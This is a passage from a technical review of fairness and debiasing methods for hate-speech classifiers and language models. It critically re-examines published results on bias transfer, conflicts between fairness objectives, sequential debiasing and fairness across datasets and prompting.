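Among classifiers whose final fine-tuning is on FDCL, the vanilla classifier scores 73.57. Only the adversarial versions beat it, and with two sources they retain 84% of the improvement from direct adversarial debiasing. All three adversarial versions also beat plain transfer significantly, by three to five points. Regularization leaves the score close to that of plain transfer.

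Jin and colleagues call the result "intriguing" but don't explain it. The amount of FDCL data was the same throughout, so the other datasets must have made the difference. Perhaps an encoder trained only on FDCL can keep the dialect information in a form the adversary can't detect, and training on a second task makes that harder.

On DWMW, plain transfer accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the vanilla score of 78.77. Joint training without debiasing already reaches about 81, and debiasing changes that by between −1.07 and +0.38 points. DWMW has few harmless tweets, so the improvement may come from the thousands of harmless posts in Gab or Stormfront. Jin and colleagues write that the combinations with Gab reduce dialect bias. The final classifiers are less biased, but not because of the debiasing.

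### Which dialect method is safer for the other biases

Jin and colleagues also state that using regularization on FDCL, instead of an adversary, "consistently improves" the correction of other biases. Their two sets of experiments allow six comparisons for group identifiers:

| Measure | Comparisons in which regularization did better |
|---|---|
| IPTTS FPRD | 6 of 6 |
| NYT accuracy | 4 of 6 |
| In-domain FPRD | 2 of 6 |

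The claim therefore holds for the template sentences but not for real posts. Even on the templates, only two of the six differences are individually significant. All six would agree in direction by chance only about 3% of the time, so the pattern is probably real, but "consistently" is too strong. For gender, regularization did better on BiasBios (a gap of 11.72 points versus 12.43), while its apparent advantage on OntoNotes depends on the single run that didn't fail.

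A developer whose classifier is fine-tuned last on FDCL has to weigh one correction against another. Only the adversary corrected dialect bias there, but it also weakened the correction for group identifiers on the templates, sometimes badly.

### When two fairness goals conflict

In *FairBranch*, Roy, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) propose a mechanism that could explain such interference. They studied models that learn several tasks with shared layers, where each task has its own classification loss and fairness loss. They define "bias transfer" as occurring when a task's predictions are less fair in the shared model than in a model trained for that task alone. They hypothesize that this happens when two tasks' fairness losses require opposite changes to the shared weights.

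Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. Two fairness gradients, **g**₁ and **g**₂, conflict if

**g**₁ · **g**₂ < 0

which means that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

Suppose the encoder had only two weights, and the gradients were **g**₁ = (4, 0) for group identifier bias and **g**₂ = (−1, 1) for dialect bias. Their dot product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, which is negative, so they conflict. Ordinary training adds the gradients to get (3, 1) and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.01, the identifier loss falls by about 0.01 × (4 × 3 + 0 × 1) = 0.12. The dialect loss changes by about −0.01 × (−1 × 3 + 1 × 1) = +0.02, so dialect bias gets worse even though training includes a term to reduce it.

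Roy and colleagues' remedy, adapted from an earlier method for accuracy, removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

**g**₁′ = **g**₁ − ( **g**₁ · **g**₂ / ‖**g**₂‖² ) **g**₂

In the example, **g**₁′ = (4, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (2, 2). The same correction turns **g**₂ into (0, 1), so the combined gradient is now (2, 3). A step of the same size lowers the identifier loss by 0.08, which is less than before the correction, and lowers the dialect loss by 0.01 instead of raising it.

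Correcting every conflict in a large model takes a lot of computation. With *T* tasks, each with a classification loss and a fairness loss, there are *T*(2*T* − 1) pairs of gradients at each shared layer, or 6 pairs for two tasks and 15 for three. FairBranch reduces this number by grouping tasks whose weights have become similar during training. Working down from near the output, it gives each group its own copy of the shared layer, then corrects fairness conflicts only within a group. It also drops a task's fairness term whenever that term conflicts with the same task's classification loss.

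Roy and colleagues tested this on US census data and photographs of celebrities, not on hate speech or any other text. From the photographs, the model predicted attributes such as "attractive", with 17 attributes in a test of gender fairness and 31 in a test of age fairness. One fairness measure was the difference between two groups in how often the model correctly predicted a positive label. A second also covered the negative label.

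Averaged over tasks, FairBranch's gaps were between 0 and 0.4 points smaller than those of separate models, and its accuracy was 0.6 to 3.6 points higher. Four methods that protect only accuracy mostly widened the gaps, by as much as 4 points. A fairness-aware competitor, L2TFMT, came close to FairBranch, with changes between −0.2 and +0.3 points. (Roy and colleagues write that no competitor reduced the average gap, but their table shows two small reductions.)

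The results support the idea that tasks can be compatible on accuracy and still conflict on fairness. For example, predicting "attractive" had relatively few accuracy conflicts with the other tasks but many fairness conflicts. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, because most of the gains over L2TFMT are tiny, Roy and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, and they didn't test the gradient correction without the branching. Some photograph tasks also remained less fair than in separate models.

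Jin and colleagues didn't measure whether their fairness gradients conflicted, so conflict is only a possible explanation for the failure of Stormfront and FDCL. Anyone with their code could test it by computing the dot product of the two gradients during joint training. Their setting also differs from FairBranch's, because each bias came with its own dataset, whereas FairBranch's tasks shared the same people and protected attribute. Conflict alone wouldn't explain why the adversarial dialect correction worked better when combined with other corrections than on its own.

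### Correcting biases one after another

Joint training requires all the data at the start, but a platform may discover a new bias only after it has corrected others. *HateDebias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for this situation, built from 23,276 English tweets labelled as hate or not hate. Each tweet comes with its author's age, gender, country and ethnicity, so the biases concern who wrote a tweet, as dialect bias does, rather than whom it mentions. Image-analysis software estimated age, gender and ethnicity from profile photographs, so these attributes contain errors.

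Lin and colleagues split the tweets into four equal parts with the same mix of labels and authors, and assigned one attribute to each part. They then trained BERT on the parts in turn, debiasing only for the attribute assigned to each. Because the order might matter, they tried all 24 possible orders. Unlike in UBM, debiasing continued at every stage and the kind of text stayed the same.

They used four debiasing methods: FGM, PGD, adversarial debiasing and contrastive learning. FGM and PGD make small, deliberately harmful changes to the word representations during training, so that the model learns to withstand them. Unlike these two, adversarial debiasing and contrastive learning use the author attributes. Contrastive learning trains the model to represent similar texts alike when the attribute differs. The table shows the false positive gap averaged over the four attributes, where lower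 is better.

| Debiasing method | All attributes together | One after another | One after another, with plain replay | One after another, with Lin and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58 | 6.17 | – | – |
| PGD | 4.37 | 5.90 | 6.02 | 5.94 |
| FGM | 4.78 | 6.10 | 6.17 | 5.67 |
| Adversary | 5.95 | 6.84 | 6.20 | 4.88 |
| Contrastive learning | 5.81 | 6.12 | 6.26 | 4.36 |

Sequential training left more bias than joint training in every comparison, including the one without debiasing. Debiasing with PGD lowered the gap by 1.21 points in joint training but by only 0.27 points in sequential training, so about a fifth of the benefit remained. With FGM, less than a tenth remained.

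Lin and colleagues interpret the difference as forgetting, but the table doesn't establish that. PGD and FGM apply the same procedure at every stage, whatever the attribute, so they make no separate correction for age that a later stage could erase. The two methods that do target an attribute increased bias even in joint training, so there was no reduction in bias to lose.

A more direct measure compares each attribute's gap at the end of the sequence with its gap just after its own stage. Suppose the gaps for the first three attributes are 6, 5 and 4 points after their own stages and 7, 5 and 6 at the end. The gaps grew by 1, 0 and 2 points, so the average loss is 1 point. Lin and colleagues computed this average for five methods designed to limit forgetting and got values from −1.60 to 0.00, so on average none of the five lost its earlier corrections. They don't report the figure for ordinary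 sequential fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much a model forgets without protection.

Their own framework combines two kinds of protection. The first is memory replay, which mixes 5% or 10% of the tweets from earlier stages into the new training data. Plain replay, which keeps a general sample of tweets, reduced bias with only one of the four methods. The framework instead keeps the tweets for which the current model assigns the lowest probability to the correct label, since bias can show up in these errors.

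The second protection is a penalty on changes in the encoder's output. Two small networks turn that output into two representations, one general and one specific to the bias being corrected. For each tweet, the penalty is the distance between the current representations and those from before the new stage. Unlike L2-SP, this penalty lets the weights change as long as the representations stay similar.

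With contrastive learning, the framework lowered the average gap from 6.12 to 4.36 points. Without the penalty on representations, the gap was 5.32, so replay and the penalty each contributed roughly half of the improvement. With the adversary, the gap fell from 6.84 to 4.88, and replay contributed slightly more than half of the improvement. The framework only slightly reduced the gap with FGM and did not reduce it with PGD.

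Accuracy also fell, from 86.59% to 83.94% with contrastive learning and from 88.14% to 83.85% with the adversary. Some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer tweets. A classifier that flagged nothing would have no false positive gap, and it would be right on the roughly 73% of training tweets that are harmless. Lin and colleagues don't report overall false positive rates, which would help check this. In one of the 24 orders, the gap was only 3.19 points but accuracy was 76.89%.

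With the framework and contrastive learning, the final gap ranged from 2.74 to 6.42 points depending on the order in which the biases were corrected. Orders that began with country averaged 5.03, while those that began with any other attribute averaged about 4.1 or 4.2. Lin and colleagues suggest that country strongly affects how the model recognizes hate, so losing an early correction for it does considerable harm to fairness. But the six orders that begin with country range from 2.87 to 6.42, so starting with another attribute does not guarantee a fairer model.

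### Spillover in language models

Two newer studies corrected one bias in a language model and measured the effect on other biases. They tested stereotypes and question answering, so their figures can't be converted into false positives in hate-speech detection. Neither study fine-tuned the corrected models on a second dataset.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. One subtracts a bias direction from the model's internal representations near the output, much as SentDebias does. Another does this in the last five layers. A third, BiasEdit, trains small networks to change some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

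Each experiment targeted gender, race, religion or profession and then tested all four with the benchmark StereoSet. An item in StereoSet gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations, one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one irrelevant. The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score is the percentage for which it prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one. The main measure combines them:

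overall score = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets an overall score of 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers coherence to 78, the overall score falls to 78 × 45 ÷ 50 = 70.2, even though the model is less biased.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 tests. Chand and colleagues attribute this to entangled concepts, such as religion, which people often write about together with ethnicity and gender roles.

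Targeting race lowered the average score for profession by 3.20 points, but targeting profession itself lowered it by almost as much, 3.16. Much of the harm may therefore come from weakening the model overall, not from exchanging one bias for another. The techniques also often failed to lower the stereotype score they targeted. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of experiments, perhaps partly because it trained on StereoSet items, and the other three did so in 35% to 45%. Religion showed the most extreme spillovers, but it has only 78 test items, so a changed preference on one item shifts the stereotype score by more than a point.

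In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found more favourable results overall, with a serious exception. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to prefer unbiased answers to questions about gender, then tested them on gender and nine other categories. The questions came from the BBQ benchmark, where half the questions come with a text that contains the answer and half with a text that gives too little information. For example, if a text says only that a man and a woman both teach at preschools, the right answer to "Who is a bad preschool teacher?" is that nobody can tell.

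Over all questions together, accuracy rose in every category for every model, including those unrelated to gender. On questions with too little information, it rose in 19 of 27 comparisons outside gender. But for physical appearance it fell in all three models:

| Model | Before gender training | After gender training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.77% | 77.75% | −11.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.60% | 43.26% | −14.34 |
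| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.07% | 85.66% | −2.41 |

Llama also got worse by 5.63 points on sexual orientation and 3.98 points on disability. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy on physical appearance rose by 9 to 25 points, so the combined figures did not show the decline.

Paraschou and colleagues describe the decline as a loss of fairness. It means that the models more often named a person without evidence, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they chose the person who fits the stereotype. The training questions also came from BBQ, and their format differed from that of the test questions mainly in offering two answers instead of three, so part of what the models learned may have been how to answer BBQ questions.

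The IPTTS score could hide the same problem in a hate-speech classifier. It sums the gaps for all group identifiers, so small improvements for many groups can offset a large increase in one group's gap. Jin and colleagues report only the total, so their results can't show whether any single group ended up worse off.

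## Methods designed to carry fairness across datasets

UBM relies on the encoder to retain the bias correction during fine-tuning, but little of the correction remained on real Gab and Stormfront posts. Other methods account for the change of dataset during debiasing, either by using examples from the target dataset or by learning features that should work on any dataset. Most of these methods don't include a round of ordinary fine-tuning, so their results can't be compared directly with UBM's.

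### A bound on unfairness in new data

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, asked how unfair a classifier can be on one dataset if it is fair on another. They measure unfairness as the gap in false positive rates between two groups, and they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ_T ≤ Δ_S + ½*d*₀ + ½*d*₁ + 8√[ (2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m* ] + λ₀ + λ₁

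- Δ_S and Δ_T are the gaps on the source and target data.
- *d*₀ and *d*₁ measure how different the harmless examples in the two datasets are, separately for each group. Each ranges from 0, when no classifier of a certain kind can tell source from target, to 2, when one can do so perfectly.
- The square-root term covers sampling error. Here *m* is the number of harmless examples from each group in each dataset, and *v* measures how flexible the classifier is.
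- λ₀ and λ₁ are the errors of the best single classifier for both datasets. Only harmless examples count here, so a classifier that flags nothing makes no errors and both terms can be zero.

Because *d*₀ and *d*₁ have equal weight, a small group counts as much as a large one. Two collections of posts could be similar overall and still differ greatly in the few posts that mention Muslims.

Suppose a classifier has a gap of 5 points on Stormfront, and a detector for Gab posts labels as Gab 70% of the harmless Gab posts that name a group and 20% of the matching Stormfront sentences. Then *d*₁ is at least 2 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 1. If *d*₀ is 0.6, the bound on the Gab gap is at least 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 points. Sampling error raises the bound further. For a linear classifier on BERT's 768 summary numbers, with 10,000 examples per group and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about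 9.9, while the largest possible gap is 1.

The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what affects fairness on the target data than for guaranteeing it. Schumann and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which they reversed the minority group's pattern in the target. A classifier trained on the source then flagged almost none of the majority's negative examples but almost all of the minority's.

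Calculating the bound requires examples from both datasets, with task and group labels, to estimate *d*₀ and *d*₁. A team that publishes a debiased encoder has no such examples from a dataset that someone else will choose later. The bound also compares one classifier on two datasets, but fine-tuning produces a different classifier, which may no longer have a small gap even on the source data.

### Using a few target examples

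Schumann and colleagues turned the bound into a training method. Its loss combines ordinary classification error, a penalty on the gap between groups, and a transfer penalty that makes the model's predictions for negative examples similar in the source and target data.

They tested it on US census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on criminal records, where it predicts reoffending. The "domains" were two ways of grouping people in a single dataset. In one test, the researchers had 1,000 examples from each gender but only 50 from each of two racial groups, and wanted to reduce the racial gap. The table shows false positive gaps with 50 examples per target group, where 0.010 is one percentage point.

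| Data and transfer | Debiasing on source only | On target only | On both | On both, with transfer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender to race | 0.038 ± 0.013 | 0.033 ± 0.019 | 0.032 ± 0.020 | 0.020 ± 0.016 |
| Census, race to gender | 0.061 ± 0.054 | 0.035 ± 0.015 | 0.020 ± 0.026 | 0.008 ± 0.009 |
| Criminal records, gender to race | 0.027 ± 0.008 | 0.041 ± 0.006 | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |
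| Criminal records, race to gender | 0.040 ± 0.004 | 0.070 ± 0.005 | 0.035 ± 0.004 | 0.019 ± 0.002 |

In the top row, the transfer method lowered the gap from 0.033 to 0.020. Over 30 runs, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the individual runs overlap a lot. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a developer who trained each model once would get a worse result from the transfer method about 30% of the time. With 100 examples per group, the advantage disappeared (0.040 against 0.038).

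The method still had the smallest gap in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset, direction and sample size. But each method's gap is the smallest it achieved on the target, so these results are probably optimistic. The experiment also changed only the grouping and kept the same records and task, whereas moving from Stormfront to Gab changes much more.

### Borrowing a group detector

Many hate-speech datasets have no group labels. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) address this by transferring a group detector instead of a debiased encoder. They train a small network on a source dataset to predict the group, such as a person's gender, from BERT's representation of a text. They then freeze the detector and use it on the target texts in place of the missing labels.

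A second small network learns the actual task from the target labels. Its loss is

loss = ℓ + β · *W*( pairs from the same text, pairs from different texts )

where ℓ is the classification loss and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each pair combines the task network's internal representation of a text with a representation from the group detector. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into the other. If the task network's representation depends on gender, pairs from the same text will differ systematically from random pairs, and the penalty will be large.

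This is direct debiasing on the target data with borrowed group information. It can succeed only if the detector works there. Leteno and colleagues show that the true dependence on the group is at most the measured dependence plus a term that grows with the detector's error rate, and they bound that rate by

target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

where *d* and λ are the same kinds of quantities as in the earlier bound. This assumes that a given text indicates the same group in both datasets.

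They tested the transfer on BiasBios, with detectors from two other sources, EEC (8,640 artificial sentences for sentiment analysis) and Marked Personas (2,700 machine-generated descriptions of people). The fairness score is 100 minus a combined gap between men and women in how often the classifier identifies the right occupation.

| Training data for the gender detector | Detector accuracy on BiasBios | Fairness | Balanced accuracy |
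|---|---|---|---|
| None (no debiasing) | – | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| 1% of BiasBios | 99.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 |
| EEC | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.2 |
| Marked Personas | 98.4 | 88.9 | 82.4 |
| Marked Personas without gendered words | 75.3 | 86.8 | 82.5 |
| The same, with domain adaptation | 98.0 | 88.7 | 82.4 |

Detectors trained on other datasets achieved about 97% of the improvement from a detector trained on BiasBios itself. But gender is easy to detect in biographies because they are full of words such as "she" and "his".

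To make the transfer harder, Leteno and colleagues deleted such words from the Marked Personas texts. The detector's accuracy on BiasBios fell to 75.3% and varied by 13.9 points between runs, and less than half of the fairness improvement remained. Domain adaptation, which also trains the detector to represent source and target texts similarly, restored most of the improvement. But they trained the adapted detector for 15,000 epochs and the unadapted one for 20, so some of the benefit may come from longer training. Fairness also didn't depend only on detector accuracy. With a weaker adaptation penalty, accuracy was 96.5% but fairness was only 87.4, slightly above the 86.8 without adaptation.

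For dialect, Leteno and colleagues tested the method only within one dataset, where the task was to classify tweets as positive or negative. It raised fairness from 61.2 to 91.4 and balanced accuracy from 72.3% to 75.2%. The dialect detector was right 88.5% of the time, so a borrowed one would probably make more errors than the borrowed gender detectors did. A hate-speech developer could try this approach with the dialect detector that Sap and colleagues used, but Leteno and colleagues did not test the method on hate speech.

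The debiased classifier's fairness might not carry over to another dataset, because a probe could still recover gender from its internal representation 96.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% without debiasing.

### Features that predict toxicity everywhere

If a word signals toxicity on one forum and not on another, a classifier trained on both could learn to ignore it. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested this idea with invariant risk minimization (IRM). The method trains on several sets of data, called environments, and looks for features from which one classifier works best in all of them:

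loss = Σ over environments *e* [ *R*_e + λ · (slope of *R*_e)² ]

*R*_e is the classification loss in environment *e*. Its slope measures how fast the loss would change if every score were multiplied by a number slightly above 1.

Suppose 90% of comments that mention a group are toxic in one environment and 80% in another. A classifier that used only the mention would do best with a score of about 2.2 in the first environment and 1.4 in the second. Any single score leaves the loss with a nonzero slope in at least one environment, so the penalty discourages using the mention. If a feature is equally reliable in both, one score can bring the slope to zero in both.

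Adragna and colleagues built such environments from Civil Comments. In each, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned a particular group. In the two training environments, 80% and 90% of the toxic comments mentioned the group, but only 10% did in the test environment. The team trained a simple classifier on frozen sentence representations, with and without the IRM penalty. The error gap below is the average of the gaps in false positives and in missed toxic comments, over ten runs.

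| Group mentioned | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, IRM | Error gap, ordinary training | Error gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| People with mental illness or learning disabilities | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM made the classifier fairer for every group, and clearly so for three of them. But the remaining gaps are very large, and random guessing would give 50% accuracy with no gap. IRM also lowered accuracy by about three to six points on data like the training data.

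Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simpler representations of a comment, the sum of its word embeddings and their average. Only the sum grows with the length of the comment. IRM was 62.3% accurate on the test environment with the sum and 50% accurate with the average. They conclude that IRM had probably learned to judge toxicity by length, which would be of little use on Twitter, where all posts are short.

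The researchers chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the test environment, so the test data were not really unknown either. In practice, a developer would have to choose these settings without seeing the new dataset.

### Treating similar comments alike

Individual fairness means that a classifier treats similar texts similarly, as in the tests that swap group names. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, argue that this should also help on new data. One of the methods they study, GLIF, adds the penalty

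(1/*n*²) Σ *K*(*x*, *x*′) · ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) )²

where *f* is the classifier's output and *K* is high for pairs of similar texts. If *K* is 1 and the two outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the pair adds 0.49 to the sum. An unrelated pair, with *K* = 0, adds nothing.

The sum includes unlabelled target texts, so a target comment can be matched with a similar source comment that has a label. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a classifier will be accurate on the target if it is accurate on the source, its penalty is low, and similar texts have similar correct labels. Their main proof assumes that a text has the same correct label in both datasets. This assumption often fails for hate speech because definitions differ, but they also give an extension for this case.

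The guarantee concerns accuracy on new data, not the gap between groups. Their toxicity experiment uses only one dataset and imitates a change of dataset by giving every group equal weight when averaging the share of harmless comments that the classifier leaves unflagged.

Mukherjee and colleagues write that the fairness methods consistently improve performance of this kind, but their results are mixed. On biographies, they took the lower of the two genders' accuracies in each occupation and averaged these over occupations. SenSeI, which needs no target data, raised this average from 77.9% to 80.2%. With GLIF, the only one of the four methods that uses target texts, it was 77.6%. On toxic comments, GLIF's balanced accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 80.7% for ordinary training and 79.1% for SenSeI.

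They also tried the reverse, using domain adaptation to make a classifier fairer. They treated comments with any of 50 identity terms as one domain and all other comments as another, then trained the model to represent both alike. One version is essentially adversarial debiasing, which had produced degenerate classifiers for Jin and colleagues on Gab. Here, balanced accuracy stayed at 80.8%, perhaps because many toxic comments are insults unrelated to identity.

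The best adaptation method made predictions more consistent when the researchers swapped identity terms, but less so than SenSeI, which kept the same prediction for 77.3% of comments. Wang and colleagues' experiments with swapped group names showed that this kind of consistency can improve while false positive gaps on real comments grow.

### Subtracting the effect of single words

*Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests a debiased toxicity detector on outside data without fine-tuning. The method, CCDF, is meant to keep what a word contributes in context and remove what it contributes alone. It uses three small classification networks on top of one encoder. One receives the whole post, another only the words in the post that appear on a list of suspect terms, and the third a combination of the two. During training, the system merges their outputs into one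 score.

When it labels a new post, the system calculates that score twice:

debiased score = score from all three networks − score from the listed words alone

For the second calculation, the method replaces the outputs of the other two networks with constants. Suppose a harmless post that contains "gay" gets a full score of 1.2, and the word alone gets 1.5. The debiased score is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so with a cut-off of zero the post is classified as harmless. An attack on gay people with a full score of 3 would get a debiased score of 1.5 and still be classified as toxic.

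Lu and colleagues trained on the FDCL tweets without spam and used Zhou and colleagues' word list. With RoBERTa-base, the false positive rate on tweets containing neutral identity terms fell from 8.40% to 2.85%, and overall F1 rose from 91.70 to 91.86.

Part of this reduction may come from the model missing more toxic tweets that mention a group. When Lu and colleagues added CCDF to a RoBERTa-large model trained on a filtered third of the data, the false positive rate for neutral identity terms fell from 8.22% to 3.83%, but F1 on those tweets also fell, from 90.21 to 86.36. Fewer false positives should raise F1, so the model must have missed more toxic tweets.

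The outside data were 6,000 sentences that people had written to test dialogue-safety systems, 600 of them toxic. CCDF raised RoBERTa-base's F1 on them from 81.78 to 86.12. (Lu and colleagues call this a weighted F1, but the ordinary model's 92.19% accuracy would give a weighted F1 of at least 89. It is probably a plain average over the two classes.)

This shows that detection improved on new data, but not that fairness did. The detector may have caught more toxic sentences or flagged fewer harmless ones, and F1 doesn't show whether it became more accurate on posts about any particular group. A detector could improve by recognizing more insults that mention no group and still flag "I am a gay man". Lu and colleagues report false positives for identity terms only on FDCL tweets, which come from the same source as the training data.

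CCDF also looks poorly suited to UBM. A version with only the combined network and no subtraction still had a false positive rate of 7.64% for neutral identity terms, so most of the correction seems to come from the subtraction, which UBM would discard.

### Filters for groups absent from training

A new dataset may mention groups that the source data never did. In *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024), Chen, Risius and colleagues present GetFair, a system that creates a separate filter for each group, including new ones. It uses a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. For a post about Muslims, it works as follows:

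1. BERT turns the post into a list of numbers.
2. The system looks up the word embedding for "Muslim", which has 300 numbers.
3. The hypernetwork turns those 300 numbers into the weights of a small filter.
4. The filter changes BERT's numbers to remove information about the group. If the post mentions several groups, the system averages the weights of their filters and applies the result once.
5. A classifier labels the filtered post.

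Chen and colleagues train the hypernetwork against an adversary, as in adversarial debiasing. Another part of the loss makes filters for related groups similar:

Σ over pairs of groups ( similarity of their names − similarity of their filters )²

If the word embeddings for "Muslim" and "Christian" have a similarity of 0.7 and the two filters have a similarity of 0.2, the pair adds 0.25. This term lets the system produce a plausible filter for a group with no training posts. When Chen and colleagues removed it, a combined measure of unfairness rose about tenfold on one dataset and almost threefold on the other.

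GetFair was tested on Jigsaw and Measuring Hate Speech, with two categories of group held out each time. The table compares it with FairReprogram, which adds trained signals to the input and was the most accurate of the five competing methods on average. Each gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between a group's error rate and the overall error rate.

| Dataset and unseen groups | GetFair accuracy | GetFair false positive gap | GetFair missed-hate gap | FairReprogram accuracy | FairReprogram false positive gap | FairReprogram missed-hate gap |
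|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw: Muslim, white | 73.7% | 0.28 | 0.87 | 68.9% | 1.76 | 5.63 |
| Jigsaw: female, Black | 77.8% | 0.11 | 5.69 | 71.0% | 0.46 | 8.78 |
| Measuring Hate Speech: religion, sexuality | 71.1% | 0.81 | 0.41 | 64.7% | 4.01 | 9.78 |
| Measuring Hate Speech: age, disability | 70.7% | 0.19 | 1.24 | 70.6% | 2.45 | 1.18 |

GetFair had smaller false positive gaps than FairReprogram in all four tests and was at least as accurate. On religion and sexuality, another competing method had slightly smaller gaps than GetFair, but that method's accuracy was 50.5% on a test set with about equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts.

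The results don't show how much bias GetFair removed, because Chen and colleagues didn't include a model without debiasing. The measure can also miss the bias that FPRD is meant to detect, because every test post mentions at least one of the unseen groups. For example, if a classifier flagged 40% of harmless posts about each group, all the gaps would be zero, even if it flagged only 10% of posts that mention no group.

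Some of the gaps are also too small to be reliable. The test set for age and disability has only 282 harmless posts, so misclassifying one more of them raises the overall false positive rate by 0.35 percentage points, which is more than the reported gap of 0.19. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs.

The unseen groups came from the same datasets as the training groups, so the platforms and annotators stayed the same. GetFair also requires labels showing which groups each new post mentions. The experiments used human annotations for this, but a platform would need a detector, whose mistakes would produce the wrong filters.

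### What each method requires

The methods that need nothing from the new dataset would best suit the publisher of a general-purpose encoder, but they have the weakest evidence of fairness on different data.

| Method | Target text | Target task labels | Group labels | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer penalty (Schumann and colleagues) | yes | yes | source and target | no |
| Borrowed group detector (Leteno and colleagues) | yes | yes | source only | no |
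| IRM (Adragna and colleagues) | only to choose settings | only to choose settings | source, to build the environments | no |
| SenSeI (Mukherjee and colleagues) | no | no | no | identity terms |
| GLIF (Mukherjee and colleagues) | yes | no | no | identity terms |
| CCDF (Lu and colleagues) | no | no | no | suspect terms |
| GetFair (Chen and colleagues) | no | no | source, and for each new post | names of the groups |

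## Large language models adapted by prompting or light tuning

Most of the experiments so far fine-tuned every weight in a model about the size of BERT. A developer with a much larger language model has two options that take less computation. One is prompting, which means writing an instruction such as "Is this post hateful? Answer yes or no" and leaving the weights unchanged. The prompt can include a few worked examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). The other is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones.

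Prompting and light tuning leave more of the starting model unchanged than UBM does, so they should better preserve a fairness correction, but they should also preserve any uncorrected bias. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than hate-speech detection.

### Gender bias before and after prompting

Steed and colleagues found little support for the bias transfer hypothesis, at least for fine-tuned models. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis with prompting instead, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

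Their main test was WinoBias, with 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either occupation, and in the other half only one reading is possible. The researchers measured bias before prompting from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. They then turned each sentence into a multiple-choice question whose options were the two occupations and "Unknown". The measure was the same in both cases:

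selection bias = how often the model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it does when the pronoun is female

If a model picks "nurse" in 20% of sentences with "he" and 70% of those with "she", the selection bias for nurses is −50 points. The overall score averages the absolute values of these gaps over 40 occupations.

Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* that the correlation between occupations' selection bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in each of the same four models. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or higher even when they told the models to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny.

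| Model and setting | Overall bias | Ambiguous sentences | Unambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before prompting | 36.87 | 46.01 | 27.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 27.79 | 48.69 | 7.30 |
| Llama 3 70B, before prompting | 21.96 | 38.37 | 5.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, zero-shot | 9.88 | 17.09 | 2.67 |
| Falcon 40B, before prompting | 29.46 | 39.73 | 19.20 |
| Falcon 40B, zero-shot | 28.23 | 45.41 | 11.04 |

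(Both papers print identical zero-shot scores for Mistral and Llama 3 8B, probably because of a copying error, so the table omits Mistral.)

Despite the high correlations, the size of the bias often changed. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the bias by more than half. In Llama 3 8B, it removed most of the bias on unambiguous sentences but slightly increased it on ambiguous ones. The models seem to rely on stereotypes when the text doesn't determine the answer.

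Worked examples had a similar effect. When Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 100 examples that went against stereotypes, with the most biased occupations appearing most often, its bias fell from 27.79 to 15.13, but the correlation was still 0.91.

### Why the result differs from fine-tuning

In Steed and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning exposed the model to a large dataset with its own skew and could change every weight. Prompting does neither, so the "before" and "after" scores come from the same network given much the same question in two formats, and they are very likely related. Steed and colleagues also used different measures before and after fine-tuning, which tends to weaken a correlation.

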